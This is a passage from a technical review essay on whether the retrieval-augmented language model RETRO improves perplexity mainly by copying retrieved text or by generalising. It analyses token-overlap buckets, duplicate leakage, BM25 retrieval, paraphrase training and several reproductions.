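This difference is positive when retrieval helps. Norlund and colleagues added up the differences in each bucket. In $\Phi(0)$, retrieval improved some token predictions and worsened others, and the total was slightly negative. The total was positive in every bucket from $\Phi(1)$ upwards, and from $\Phi(3)$ upwards retrieval worsened hardly any predictions.

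Since $\Phi(0)$ has a net loss, the overlapping tokens account for more than the entire 11 percent improvement. Norlund and colleagues concluded that RETRO's gains come "almost exclusively" from copying tokens verbatim out of the retrieved passages.

The number of tokens in each bucket jumps between $n=64$ and $n=65$, and so does the summed gain. Suppose a neighbour $N$ is identical to the previous chunk and its continuation $F$ is identical to the current one. The first token of the current chunk then ends a run of 65 matching tokens, the second ends a run of 66, and the last ends a run of 128. Each such pair of duplicate chunks adds one token to every bucket from 65 to 128 and none to the buckets below. Norlund and colleagues inferred from the jump that duplicates of this kind are common in their data.

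The position of the jump is also a clue to what the duplicates are. If the copied document's chunks began 10 tokens later, the tokens would fall into buckets 55 to 118 instead. A jump at exactly 65 requires two texts with chunk boundaries in the same places, which happens when they are identical from the first word. Code files that open with the same licence notice would produce this jump, and so would a news story that two websites published in full.

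Copies this long are clearly leakage, but an overlap of one or two words may not be. Norlund and colleagues plotted the gain for each bucket but didn't report what share of the total comes from the long runs. Their finding that nearly all of the gain is on overlapping tokens therefore doesn't measure how much of it is due to leaked documents.

### How both sets of results can be true

Borgeaud and colleagues found a gain on chunks with little overlap, but Norlund and colleagues found no net gain on tokens without overlap. These results are compatible because a chunk with little overlap can contain many overlapping tokens.

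The cleanest of the three invented chunks in the explanation of filtered bits-per-byte shows how both results can hold. Its longest shared run was 6 tokens, and RETRO needed 194 bits to encode it where the baseline needed 200. Suppose RETRO saved 8 bits on the tokens that occur in a retrieved passage and lost 2 bits on the rest. The chunk passes the 12.5 percent filter, so Borgeaud and colleagues would report that RETRO scores 3 percent better on it. Sorting its tokens into buckets shows a gain of 8 bits for $n>0$ and a loss of 2 bits for $n=0$, which is the pattern that Norlund and colleagues found.

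Many small shifts in probability towards words in a retrieved passage can produce a net saving, without a single long run of copied text. If 30 of the 64 tokens occur in the passage, raising their probabilities by an average of about 20 percent saves 8 bits. Lowering the probabilities of the other 34 by an average of about 4 percent loses 2 bits.

So Norlund and colleagues are right that a gain at the 12.5 percent limit doesn't show that RETRO is better at predicting words it hasn't retrieved. Whether the gain is evidence of generalisation depends on how RETRO picks the right words out of a retrieved passage. It could continue a matching phrase, or use the meaning of the passage to work out which of its words belongs in the new sentence.

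### The buckets depend on the word to predict

The buckets can't settle this, because of how Norlund and colleagues defined them. (This objection is an argument from the definition of $\Phi(n)$, not an experimental result.) Putting a token in a bucket requires knowing what the token is, and RETRO doesn't have this information when it makes its prediction. A token enters a bucket above 0 only if a retrieved passage contains it. The buckets therefore separate cases where the passages contained the right word from cases where they didn't, and we would expect retrieval to help more when they did.

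In fact, the same pattern can appear when retrieval is useless. Suppose the words in the retrieved passages have a combined probability of 40 percent without retrieval, and one of them is indeed the next word 40 percent of the time. With retrieval on, the model raises their combined probability to 50 percent for no good reason. It scales all of these words up equally and all other words down equally:

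| Next word | How often | Change in its probability | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| occurs in a passage | 40% | × 1.25 | −0.22 |
| doesn't occur in one | 60% | × 0.83 | +0.18 |

On average, the loss rises by about 0.02, so the model would do better without retrieval, even though its predictions improve on the overlapping tokens and get worse on the others. If the next word came from a passage 50 percent of the time, the same shift would lower the average loss by about 0.02, and the signs in the table would be the same. The 11 percent improvement shows that retrieval helped in the Swedish experiment, but the signs of the gains in the buckets add little evidence for this.

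The net loss at $n=0$ has the same explanation. Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that gives more to the words in a passage has less left for all others. In kNN-LM, the size of this loss follows from the formula for mixing retrieved words into the language model's predictions:

$$P'(w)=\lambda P_{k\mathrm{NN}}(w)+(1-\lambda)P_{\mathrm{LM}}(w)$$

$P_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the probability from the language model, $P_{k\mathrm{NN}}$ is the probability from the retrieved words, and $\lambda$ is the weight on retrieval. If the right word isn't among the retrieved ones, $P_{k\mathrm{NN}}$ is 0. With $\lambda=0.25$, the word's probability then falls by a quarter and its loss rises by 0.29. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that retrieval improved the prediction of only 42 percent of the test tokens in Wikitext103, but lowered the perplexity overall because the large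 gains on those tokens outweighed the small losses on the rest.

Sorting by the correct word also hides the cases where copying fails. In the example above, the sentence and the passage both contain "the old bridge", but the passage continues with "in" and the sentence with "after". A model that copies would give "in" a high probability and do badly on "after". But "after" goes into $\Phi(1)$, because "bridge after" doesn't occur in the passage. $\Phi(4)$ contains only words that follow the same three words in both texts, so it should contain hardly any losses. The result for the higher buckets is good evidence that RETRO copies when the texts match, but it doesn't show how often copying makes its predictions worse.

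One could avoid this by sorting on the preceding words alone. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) did something similar for kNN-LM in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, grouping predictions by the similarity between the text so far and the best-matching retrieved context. The model can measure this similarity before it predicts the next word. kNN-LM gained most where the similarity was highest, and they found much the same pattern when they measured similarity by shared words. This supports the idea that overlap matters without selecting on the outcome, although kNN-LM is a much simpler system than RETRO. *GNN-LM* (2021), which presented another language model with retrieval, instead grouped test tokens by whether the retrieved contexts continued with the right word. It also reported larger gains where they did, but the objection to $\Phi(n)$ applies to this result too.

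The objection matters most for facts. In the example, RETRO might predict "1987" because it follows "in" in the passage, which would be copying in the narrow sense. It might also use the passage's information about when the bridge closed. The token is in $\Phi(2)$ either way. If the sentence ended "in the late eighties" instead, "late" and "eighties" would be in $\Phi(0)$, even if RETRO had predicted them from the year in the passage. But writers tend to repeat names and dates in the same form, as with the team name "Tyrone" in the article on the 2021 football final, so the most useful information in a database usually counts as overlap.

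$\Phi(1)$ is especially hard to interpret. For a token in this bucket, the preceding token doesn't match, so the model can't be continuing an exact phrase. Norlund and colleagues still found a net gain there. Some of it may come from near-copies, where the match resumes after a changed word or different punctuation. (In the example, the sentence has "damaged its arches" and the passage has "damaged two of its arches".) The rest could come from RETRO making every word in the passage a little more likely, or from picking a particular word by its meaning. The measurement therefore doesn't show that all of the gain comes from verbatim copying.

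The buckets do show that, in this model, retrieval brings no net benefit when the next word is missing from the retrieved passages. Retrieval improved the prediction of some tokens in $\Phi(0)$, but the losses on other tokens were slightly larger. Some of the improvements may come from passages on a related topic, since a passage about bridges could make words like "masonry" or "span" more likely even if it doesn't contain them. There is little reason to look for an explanation other than copying for long runs, certainly those above 64 tokens, but the explanation for short runs remains open.

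### Would a larger RETRO give the same result?

Norlund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used one of the smaller RETRO models, but they note that the gain from retrieval stayed constant with model size in DeepMind's experiments. They speculate that larger models mainly improve on non-overlapping tokens, and say this wouldn't change their conclusion. That is true if the improvement comes from the larger model's parameters, since it would then also appear with retrieval off. But if it came from retrieval, it would be the kind of generalisation they failed to find.

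The total gain could stay the same across model sizes while falling on different tokens. Larger models may use the passages differently, since Borgeaud and colleagues found that their 172-million-parameter model benefited from up to 10 neighbours and their 7-billion-parameter model from up to 40. NVIDIA included larger models in its separate reproduction of RETRO but didn't sort their gains by token in this way.

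The second limitation is the amount of data. The Swedish dataset of 52 billion tokens is only about 2.5 percent of the size of DeepMind's, because the group lacked the computing power and the open text for more. To check that their version worked properly, they compared its gains with the nearest published ones:

| | Norlund and colleagues | Borgeaud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 7% (loss 3.05 to 2.83) | about 2% (0.92 to 0.90 bits-per-byte) |
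| Code from GitHub | 42% | about 53% |

Both tests use web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but the Swedish test uses the Pile-CC selection and DeepMind's uses C4. DeepMind's C4 result is for its 425-million-parameter model with a database of 36 billion tokens, so the sizes are roughly comparable. Its GitHub result is for its largest model and full database. Norlund and colleagues acknowledged that the figures aren't directly comparable but thought they indicated that their model worked.

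They probably do, since a faulty version would be unlikely to gain more than the original. But a gain of 7 percent, compared with 2 percent in the original, may also mean that the Swedish data contained more duplicates. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled a test document. According to a second paper on the same dataset, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023), the Swedish group relied on the makers of the Pile and RealNews to remove duplicates. But Lee and colleagues had found many near-duplicates in RealNews, and the jump at $n=65$ also suggests that the Swedish data contained duplicates.

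Duplicates can affect more than the highest buckets. Norlund and colleagues expect a model to learn to copy if the passages retrieved during training match the text too literally. Such a model would shift more probability towards retrieved words everywhere and predict all other words less well. Sorting only the tokens of chunks that pass the 12.5 percent filter would have tested the claim of Borgeaud and colleagues directly. It would also have helped to do this with a model trained on cleaner text.

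The training was also very short, which the paper doesn't list among its limitations. At 16 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens per step, 140,000 steps cover at most 2.3 billion tokens. DeepMind trained RETRO on about 419 billion, more than 180 times as many. A network may well learn the simple rule of copying the next word from a matching passage long before it learns to combine a passage with information stored in its weights. Without measurements from longer training, we can't tell whether the net loss at $n=0$ would have turned into a gain.

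A last limitation is that the baseline is RETRO[OFF], which was trained with retrieved passages and then tested without them. If it had come to depend on them, it would do worse than a model trained without them, and the gain from retrieval would look too large. Norlund and colleagues lacked the resources to train a separate baseline, but they point out that RETRO[OFF] and the baseline scored almost the same in DeepMind's experiments. This is good evidence that the model's design doesn't cause such dependence, but it doesn't show whether the same holds after their much shorter training. Any dependence would also affect the measured size of the gain more than its distribution across tokens, unless it were stronger for some kinds of token than for others.

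### Support and doubts from other studies

Much of the later support comes from the same group. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that the gain on a chunk correlates more strongly with the number of tokens the chunk shares with the retrieved passages than with the distance between their vectors, so they tried a search method based on shared words. Their count of shared tokens includes the words RETRO has to predict, so it selects on the outcome just as $\Phi(n)$ does. Two years later, *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, 2025) still treats shared wording as the main reason retrieval lowers perplexity. But it also says that counting shared single tokens is "clearly not the full story", and that word order and similarity of meaning need more study.

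Evidence from outside the group is less direct. Besides grouping predictions by similarity, Drozdov and colleagues removed every passage from kNN-LM's database that shared a run of 8 or more words with the test text, along with the words around it. The effect depended heavily on the kind of text:

| Test perplexity | Wikitext103 | PG-19 (books) |
|---|---|---|
| without retrieval | 18.65 | 50.95 |
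| with the full database | 16.12 | 43.93 |
| with long shared runs removed | 18.05 | 44.97 |

When the gain is converted to loss, 22 percent of it remains on Wikipedia articles and 84 percent on books, which repeat each other much less. None of the remaining gain depends on a long passage shared with the test text, but all of it is on words that the search found, since kNN-LM can only make retrieved words more likely. If RETRO behaves similarly, a substantial part of its gain on text with few duplicates could come from the low buckets, where it is least clear that "copying" is the right word.

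*Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer* (Rubin and Berant, 2023) tested a modified RETRO that retrieves earlier parts of the same long document, such as a book or a collection of code. It searched with BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query. On a collection of books, its perplexity was 14.60, compared with 15.00 for a similar model without retrieval. Rubin and Berant also trained a model that learns what to retrieve, which reached 13.91.

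Rubin and Berant used another language model to label a passage "gold" if it made the next chunk easier to predict than the text just before that chunk did. The models with retrieval improved most when they had found a gold passage, but they also improved without one. Copying could still explain the improvements without a gold passage, because a passage can miss the gold label and still contain some of the next words. Rubin and Berant didn't separate the gains on those words from the rest.

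BM25 retrieved the passages that shared the most words with the query, but those passages didn't share more words with the next chunk. The model that had learned what to retrieve found passages containing more of the next chunk's words than a version trained only on word matches did. Overlap with the next chunk therefore seems to go with lower perplexity in this system too, even when retrieval isn't based on shared words.

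None of these studies repeats the token-by-token comparison on a larger RETRO or a cleaner dataset. Norlund and colleagues instead suggested training RETRO on passages that resemble the text in meaning but not in wording, so that the model can't gain by copying and has a reason to learn something else.

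## Changing what the model retrieves

Both the overlap filter and the token buckets sort the test text and leave the retrieved passages as they are. This makes it hard to establish what causes the gain, because text with a lot of overlap is often easier to predict anyway. One can avoid this problem by changing the passages and keeping the test text the same. If the model's parameters $\theta$ also stay the same, the effect of replacing passages $R$ with other passages $R'$ is

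$$\Delta=\mathcal L(X\mid\theta,R)-\mathcal L(X\mid\theta,R')$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the text $X$. A positive value means that $R'$ helps more. Only the passages differ between the two terms, so the difference must come from them.

The simplest experiment is to turn retrieval off. This shows that the retrieved passages cause the gain, but not which of their properties matters. An ideal test of whether the model needs shared wording would give it the same information once in the words of the text it is predicting and once in different words. This is hard to do because passages that share more words with a text also tend to be closer to it in subject.

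### Removing half of each passage

Borgeaud and colleagues trained separate versions of a small RETRO on parts of the retrieved text. On C4, the neighbour $N$ alone brought 22 percent of the full gain and the continuation $F$ alone 56 percent. These add up to only 78 percent, so $N$ and $F$ help more together than their separate gains would suggest. Copying would explain this, but so could using the meaning of the passage. A model that receives only $F$ can't check whether $F$ continues a passage like the previous chunk. With $N$, it can make that comparison, and a word-for-word match means that $F$ is probably the next chunk. $N$ also makes $F$ easier to understand, for instance by naming the person referred to as "she" in $F$.

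The gain from $N$ alone could come from copies with different chunk boundaries. If the copy's chunk begins 20 tokens later, $N$ contains the first 20 tokens of the next chunk. Related passages that mention the right names could also produce the gain. Copies with the same chunk boundaries can't, because $N$ would then only repeat what the model has already read.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the passages at test time, because each version also trained on its own kind of retrieved text. In another experiment, Borgeaud and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied only the number of neighbours at test time. Their smallest model scored 0.98 on C4 without retrieval, 0.84 with one neighbour and 0.82 at best with more, so a single neighbour produced almost 90 percent of the gain. With 100 neighbours, the score worsened to 0.85. This pattern is consistent with most of the gain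 coming from a single near-copy, but the nearest neighbour is also likely to be the most informative passage on the subject.

The researchers also removed position information from the cross-attention layers. This information normally tells the model how far apart a retrieved token and the current token are, assuming that both chunks start at the same place. Without it, the score on C4 worsened only from 0.822 to 0.826 bits-per-byte. RETRO therefore doesn't depend on finding a retrieved token at a fixed distance from the current one. If it copies, it can use the words themselves to find its place in the passage.

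### Searching by shared words

Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) changed how RETRO searches. They started from the correlation study mentioned earlier, which compared the fall in perplexity on each chunk with shared tokens and with vector similarity (the negative squared distance). Spearman's correlation compares rankings, while Pearson's compares values. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

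| Quantities compared | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| gain and shared tokens | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| gain and vector similarity | 0.328 | 0.134 |
| shared tokens and vector similarity | 0.464 | 0.515 |

Since shared tokens and vector similarity are themselves related, some of the correlation between gain and vector similarity may be due to shared tokens. A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities go together when a third is held constant. For the gain $g$ and vector similarity $v$, with shared tokens $o$ held constant, it is

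$$\rho_{gv\cdot o}=\frac{\rho_{gv}-\rho_{go}\,\rho_{ov}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{go}^2)(1-\rho_{ov}^2)}}=\frac{0.328-0.494\times0.464}{\sqrt{(1-0.494^2)(1-0.464^2)}}\approx 0.13$$

The same calculation for shared tokens, with vector similarity held constant, gives 0.41. (Doostmohammadi and colleagues didn't publish these two figures, but they can be calculated from the table.) Vector similarity thus has little connection with the gain once shared tokens are accounted for. However, this comparison selects on the outcome, as the buckets $\Phi(n)$ do.

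Changing the search method avoids this selection, because the search uses only the previous chunk, which the model has already read. Doostmohammadi and colleagues replaced dense retrieval with BM25. For a query chunk $q$ and a stored text $d$, the BM25 score is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{M-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\Big)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar d\,\big)}$$

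Here $M$ is the number of stored texts, $n_t$ is the number that contain the word $t$, $f(t,d)$ is how often $t$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ is the length of $d$, and $\bar d$ is the average length. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among a million stored texts, a word that occurs in 900,000 of them has a weight of 0.11, and a name that occurs in ten has a weight of 11.5. The fraction grows each time a word is repeated, but by less each time. The constant $k_1$ controls how fast this growth levels off, and $b$ controls how much the fraction shrinks for long texts. With $k_1=0.9$, the value in this experiment, and a text of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.31 for two and 1.74 for ten. Word order does not affect the score.

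The model had trained with neighbours from dense retrieval, and its weights stayed the same throughout the test:

| Search method | Perplexity | Bits-per-byte | Perplexity compared with dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| no retrieval | 14.00 | 0.984 | +28.8% |
| dense | 10.87 | 0.889 | – |
| dense, reordered by BM25 | 10.46 | 0.875 | −3.8% |
| BM25 | 8.95 | 0.817 | −17.7% |

Retrieval lowers the loss by 0.25 with dense search and by 0.45 with BM25, a 77 percent larger reduction. Switching from dense search to BM25 lowers perplexity by 1.92, or 17.7 percent. Doostmohammadi and colleagues report 13.7 percent because they divide 1.92 by 14.00, the perplexity of the model without retrieval.

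The third row shows the result of using BM25 to choose among the 1,000 nearest passages from dense search, which takes much less computation than searching the whole database with BM25. The paper's introduction puts the share of BM25's advantage that this achieves at 24.7 percent, while its results section puts it at 21.3 percent. The table's perplexities support the lower figure.

This experiment shows that passages chosen for their shared words lower perplexity more than passages chosen by vector distance. It is much better evidence than the correlations, but it doesn't show that copying is responsible. BM25 weights rare names heavily, so it tends to find passages about the same people and places, which can be more informative as well as easier to copy from. A passage that shares words with the query also may not share words with the next chunk. Rubin and Berant found in their experiments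 with long documents that BM25 increased only the overlap with the query. Doostmohammadi and colleagues didn't report how much their BM25 passages overlapped with the text to predict, or which tokens the model predicted better.

The dense search was also approximate, whereas BM25 looked for the exact best matches. Only 22.1 percent of the four best BM25 passages were among the 1,000 nearest in the dense search, so the methods mostly found different text. Copies with different chunk boundaries may partly explain this. If the boundaries are 32 tokens apart, a stored chunk still shares half its text with the query, including any rare names in that half, but its average vector may be quite different.

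The searches also covered slightly different text. During validation, dense search used both the training and validation text, while Doostmohammadi and colleagues describe building the BM25 index on the training text alone. This difference can't explain BM25's advantage, since BM25 had slightly less text to choose from.

The experiment is not independent of the token-by-token comparison by Norlund and colleagues, because the two papers have the same four authors, use the same dataset and share much of their code. If duplicates in the data encouraged the model to copy, they would have affected both results. Ram and colleagues (2023), cited by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, provide some outside support. They also obtained lower perplexity with BM25 than with BERT-based search, using language models that received the retrieved passages in their prompts.

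### Training with limited overlap

Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) instead limited the overlap during training and left retrieval unchanged at test time. They started with an already trained 345-million-parameter GPT model from NVIDIA, added RETRO's retrieval layers, and trained the old and new weights together. The retrieval database was the training set of the Pile.

For each chunk, they retrieved 20 candidates and counted the tokens that each one, including its continuation, shared with the query chunk. They divided the possible range of 0 to 64 shared tokens into ten steps and trained a separate model for each upper limit on overlap. Each model received the two candidates with the most overlap within its limit. If there were fewer than two, zeros took their place. Another model received only zeros. All the models trained on the same input chunks, for up to 10,000 steps of 128 sequences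 each.

Test perplexity changed abruptly with the limit. Models trained with fewer than 32 shared tokens stayed at a perplexity of about 10, however long they trained. Those with a limit of 38 or more eventually reached about 5.6. The model with a limit of 38 took noticeably longer, and raising the limit beyond 51 made little difference. In the models that reached the lower perplexity, the average overlap during training was around 30 tokens.

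All of these models received the same kind of unfiltered passages in the test, so the weaker ones had useful text available but hadn't learned to use it. This is evidence that RETRO doesn't easily learn to use related passages for their meaning, since training with passages that share 25 or 30 tokens should otherwise have brought at least some of the benefit. The result also suggests that RETRO may copy so much because the new layers first learn to attend to retrieved text from exact matches.

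However, a low limit also excluded the passages closest to the query in subject, and it must have replaced more neighbours with zeros, so the weaker models had less retrieved text to learn from. The count also includes common words and punctuation, and it measures overlap with the query chunk instead of the chunk to predict. The limit at which training succeeded therefore does not measure how much text a model must be able to copy. A model trained for much longer, or from scratch, might also need less overlap.

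Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann tested some of the models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with short answers. They supplied two relevant passages with each question and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from punctuation and spacing. The models that had learned to use retrieval did about twice as well as the others. Copying the answer from a passage helps on this task, but the model usually has to use the question to decide what to copy, because the passage won't contain the question followed by its answer. Some of what a model learns from overlapping text therefore seems to carry over to a task where continuing a matching phrase isn't enough.

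### When hardly anything overlaps

*RETRO-LI* (Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues, 2024), from IBM and ETH Zürich, provides another test of what retrieval contributes without much shared text. It adds RETRO's layers to a small model built on GPT-2 and uses small databases with almost no token overlap. Rashiti and colleagues trained the model on Wikitext103, then tested it without further training on other kinds of text, each with a suitable database.

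They included a control that is missing from a plain comparison between retrieval and no retrieval. They replaced the neighbours with the input text itself and hid the continuations. The additional layers were still active but received no new information. In a separate test, they added random noise to the word vectors of the real neighbours. In the strongest setting, the standard deviation of the noise was as large as the average absolute value of the numbers in the vectors. These are perplexities for models trained without noise:

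| Test text | No retrieval | Input instead of neighbours | Real neighbours | Neighbours with strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext103 | 20.62 | 19.74 | 19.60 | 19.66 |
| BBC News | 130.31 | 129.63 | 127.82 | 128.49 |
| Reuters | 168.91 | 157.30 | 154.73 | 155.54 |
| SlimPajama (mostly web text) | 489.46 | 485.84 | 475.23 | 478.18 |

On Wikitext103, 86 percent of the improvement remained without the neighbours, so that share must have come from the additional layers and their training. Rashiti and colleagues concluded that retrieval itself helps the model cope with new kinds of text. The results for BBC News and SlimPajama fit this conclusion, since the neighbours account for about three quarters of the improvement there, but on Reuters they account for less than a fifth.

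Real neighbours lowered the perplexity by 0.7 percent on Wikitext103 and by 2.2 percent on SlimPajama, the largest effect on any of the eight test sets. The benefit is small compared with 22 percent for dense retrieval in the Swedish experiment. The lack of overlap is an obvious explanation, but the databases were also tiny, with between 570,000 and 2.9 billion tokens for the new kinds of text, and may have contained little of use.

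Rashiti and colleagues found that the noise raised perplexity by no more than 1 percent and took this as a sign that the model tolerates imprecise retrieval. But removing the neighbours altogether raised it by little more than 2 percent. Strong noise removed between 26 and 43 percent of the benefit of real neighbours, depending on the test set. The noise also doesn't separate wording from meaning, because it blurs the vectors that carry both.

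### Paraphrased passages

Paraphrases come closest to the ideal comparison because they can keep the information while changing the words. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann used them in a second round of training. Each chunk's context consists of two neighbours and two continuations, and they replaced one of these four, chosen at random, with a paraphrase of the input chunk written by Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

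The paraphrases made training faster. The successful models came close to their best perplexity after about 3,000 steps instead of 5,000, a saving of 40 percent in training data. (This doesn't include the cost of writing the paraphrases.) The model with a limit of 32 tokens, which had failed before, now learned to use retrieval after about 5,500 steps. But the best perplexity was worse than before, at 6.1 compared with 5.6. On Natural Questions, the models with paraphrases did about as well as those without them:

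| Overlap limit | Exact answers after 4,000 steps | After 7,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| below 25 tokens | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| below 32 tokens | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| below 38 tokens | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| below 44 tokens | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| no limit | 9.8% | 10.7% |

So paraphrased context helps a model learn to use retrieval, but this experiment can't show that the model learns from meaning instead of shared words. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann instructed Llama to keep the same length and order of information, and they wanted the paraphrases to share a good number of words with the original. The paraphrases raised the overlap most in the models with low limits, but the model with a limit of 25 tokens still didn't learn to use retrieval, even though it regularly received a passage with the same meaning as its input. In the models with high limits, training became faster although the overlap hardly changed,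 which suggests that the number of shared words isn't the only thing that matters.

It is also odd that paraphrasing the input chunk speeds up training. The model has already read this chunk when it uses the retrieved passages, so a paraphrase gives it little new information about the next chunk. Perhaps paraphrasing helps the new layers learn to match retrieved text with the model's own text, after which the real continuations become useful. That would explain both the faster training and the worse final perplexity, since half of the paraphrases replace a continuation.

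Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, used paraphrases with much less shared wording, but with a different type of model. They trained small models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia passages while receiving a paraphrase of the complete passage through cross-attention. They asked the paraphrasing model to make the text look as different as possible without changing its meaning. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and identical texts score 100 percent. The paraphrases averaged 13 percent, or 7 percent without names and digits.

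Samuel and colleagues also trained models that received a random, unrelated passage in 25 or 50 percent of cases. They then removed the retrieved text from all models, put a simple linear layer in place of the cross-attention, and measured what the models could do on their own. These are the scores for the largest size, with 98 million parameters:

| Context in training | Factual knowledge (T-REx) | Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | Grammatical structure |
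|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.6 | 46.0 | 78.1 |
| paraphrase, 50% random | 49.1 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| paraphrase, 25% random | 48.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| always a paraphrase | 41.5 | 37.5 | 80.2 |

The scores use different scales, but higher is better for all of them. The models that could rely on paraphrases stored fewer facts in their parameters, and this effect weakened when some of the passages were random. If they had ignored the paraphrases, they would have needed to store as many facts as the model without retrieval. This is indirect evidence that a model can learn to take information from a passage that shares little phrasing with the text it is predicting.

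The model may still copy individual words, because names and numbers often survive in a paraphrase. But to restore a missing name, it has to work out which name in the paraphrase belongs in the gap. This is closer to understanding the passage than to continuing a matching phrase, but it would count as overlap in Norlund and colleagues' buckets. The result may not carry over to RETRO, because these models see the text on both sides of a gap and, except when given a random paraphrase, receive a paraphrase of the passage they have to complete.

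Samuel and colleagues also switched retrieval back on for LAMBADA, where the model has to supply a missing word that depends on earlier sentences. When the retrieved text was the whole passage, including the missing word, the models got the word right 97 to 99 percent of the time. The models could still copy this well after the kind of training that Norlund and colleagues suggested for RETRO. Training RETRO on paraphrases might therefore teach it to use meaning as well, but it probably wouldn't stop it from exploiting leaked test text.

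## Larger models, real tasks and cleaned databases

If the database contains copies of the test text, those copies may explain part of a drop in perplexity. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a task where copying is legitimate, such as answering questions from an encyclopedia, or one with no test text to copy, such as writing something new. They can also remove the copies from what the model retrieves.

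### Natural Questions

Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with short answers. They trained the 7.5-billion-parameter model for another 25,000 steps on such questions and gave it 20 Wikipedia passages for each one. The passages came from Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a separate search system that learns to match questions with passages that answer them. They padded each question on the left so the word "answer:" ended at token 64, the first position where RETRO can use retrieved text.

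RETRO gave exactly the right answer to 45.5 percent of the test questions, compared with 30.4 percent for a closed-book baseline of about the same size that receives no passages. RETRO may well have copied many of its answers, but the task is to find the answer in a supplied passage, so this copying isn't leakage and the 15-point gain is a real benefit of retrieval.

Other systems made better use of the passages. Fusion-in-Decoder, an earlier system built on T5, reached 51.4 percent with passages from the same search. Giving RETRO more than 20 passages didn't help. Borgeaud and colleagues guessed that T5's structure and training make Fusion-in-Decoder rely more on the retrieved text than RETRO does, and suggested looking for ways to force RETRO to rely on it more.

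This diagnosis is slightly odd for a model that copies so readily. In ordinary text, though, a good neighbour often repeats the words RETRO has just read, so RETRO can use them to find where to copy from. A question may share only a name or two with the sentence that answers it. If RETRO's original training mostly taught it to continue matching text, it would have had to learn much of question answering during the additional 25,000 steps.

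### Better perplexity, similar test scores

NVIDIA's researchers also reproduced RETRO from scratch. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) trained RETRO models with 148 million, 410 million, 1.5 billion and 9.5 billion parameters. For each one, they trained a GPT model, an ordinary language model with the same main layers, on the same text for the same number of steps. The database was the training text itself, 330 billion tokens in 5.3 billion chunks. Unlike DeepMind's RETRO, these models therefore couldn't retrieve anything that was missing from GPT's training data.

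On held-out text, retrieval lowered perplexity from 17.76 to 12.99 for the smallest models, from 13.18 to 10.06 for the next size, and from 10.18 to 8.10 at 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell by 10 to 11 percent in each case, about as much as in the Swedish reproduction. Wang and colleagues don't describe measuring or removing overlap between the held-out text and the database, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from copies.

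They also ran the models on nine standard tests of language understanding, without any training on the tests. For most of them, the model is given several possible answers, and its choice is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Wang and colleagues classed two of the tests as knowledge-intensive. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions. These are the percentages of correct answers, first for GPT and then for RETRO:

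| Size of RETRO | HellaSwag | BoolQ | Average of all nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 million | 31.3 → 36.2 | 59.3 → 61.8 | 46.7 → 47.4 |
| 410 million | 43.2 → 46.2 | 57.4 → 57.2 | 50.0 → 50.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 56.7 → 59.0 | 62.2 → 62.7 | 54.3 → 55.0 |
| 9.5 billion | 72.3 → 70.6 | 67.3 → 70.7 | 60.0 → 60.5 |

Retrieval improves average accuracy on the tasks far less than it improves perplexity. It lowers perplexity about as much as tripling the model's size does. The 410-million-parameter RETRO scores 10.06, and the GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scores 10.18. But the small RETRO gets 50.4 percent of the test answers right, compared with 54.3 percent for the larger GPT. Retrieval raised average accuracy by 0.4 points at the smaller size, while making GPT larger raised it by 4.3 points.

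One possible explanation is that much of the perplexity gain comes from repeated text, which is common in long web documents but of little use on these tests. The search may also find less relevant passages for a short test question than for a chunk of an article, or most of the tests may not require the kind of knowledge a database can supply. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a perplexity gain from retrieval isn't interchangeable with the same gain from a larger model.

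Even the small improvement at the largest size depends on a single test, HANS, where RETRO gained 5.7 points. HANS tests whether a model falls for superficial patterns when it judges if one sentence follows from another, and it's hard to see how retrieved facts would help with this. Averaged over the other eight tests, the largest RETRO does very slightly worse than GPT. On HellaSwag, RETRO's advantage shrinks with size and then reverses, and the same happened when Wang and colleagues trained the models on HellaSwag first. Leakage could affect HellaSwag too, because RETRO may be able to retrieve the true ending of a passage if the database contains the page it came from.

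Wang and colleagues also tried putting RETRO's best passage at the start of GPT's input. GPT's accuracy on HellaSwag then dropped to between 24 and 25 percent at every size, though the largest model had scored 72.3 percent without the passage. They blamed noisy passages and concluded that a model needs to be trained with retrieval to benefit from it. But HellaSwag offers four endings, so random guessing would score about 25 percent, and one irrelevant passage shouldn't make a good model guess at random. A problem with the input format seems at least as likely, so the result is weak evidence about the value of RETRO's training.

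### Writing new text

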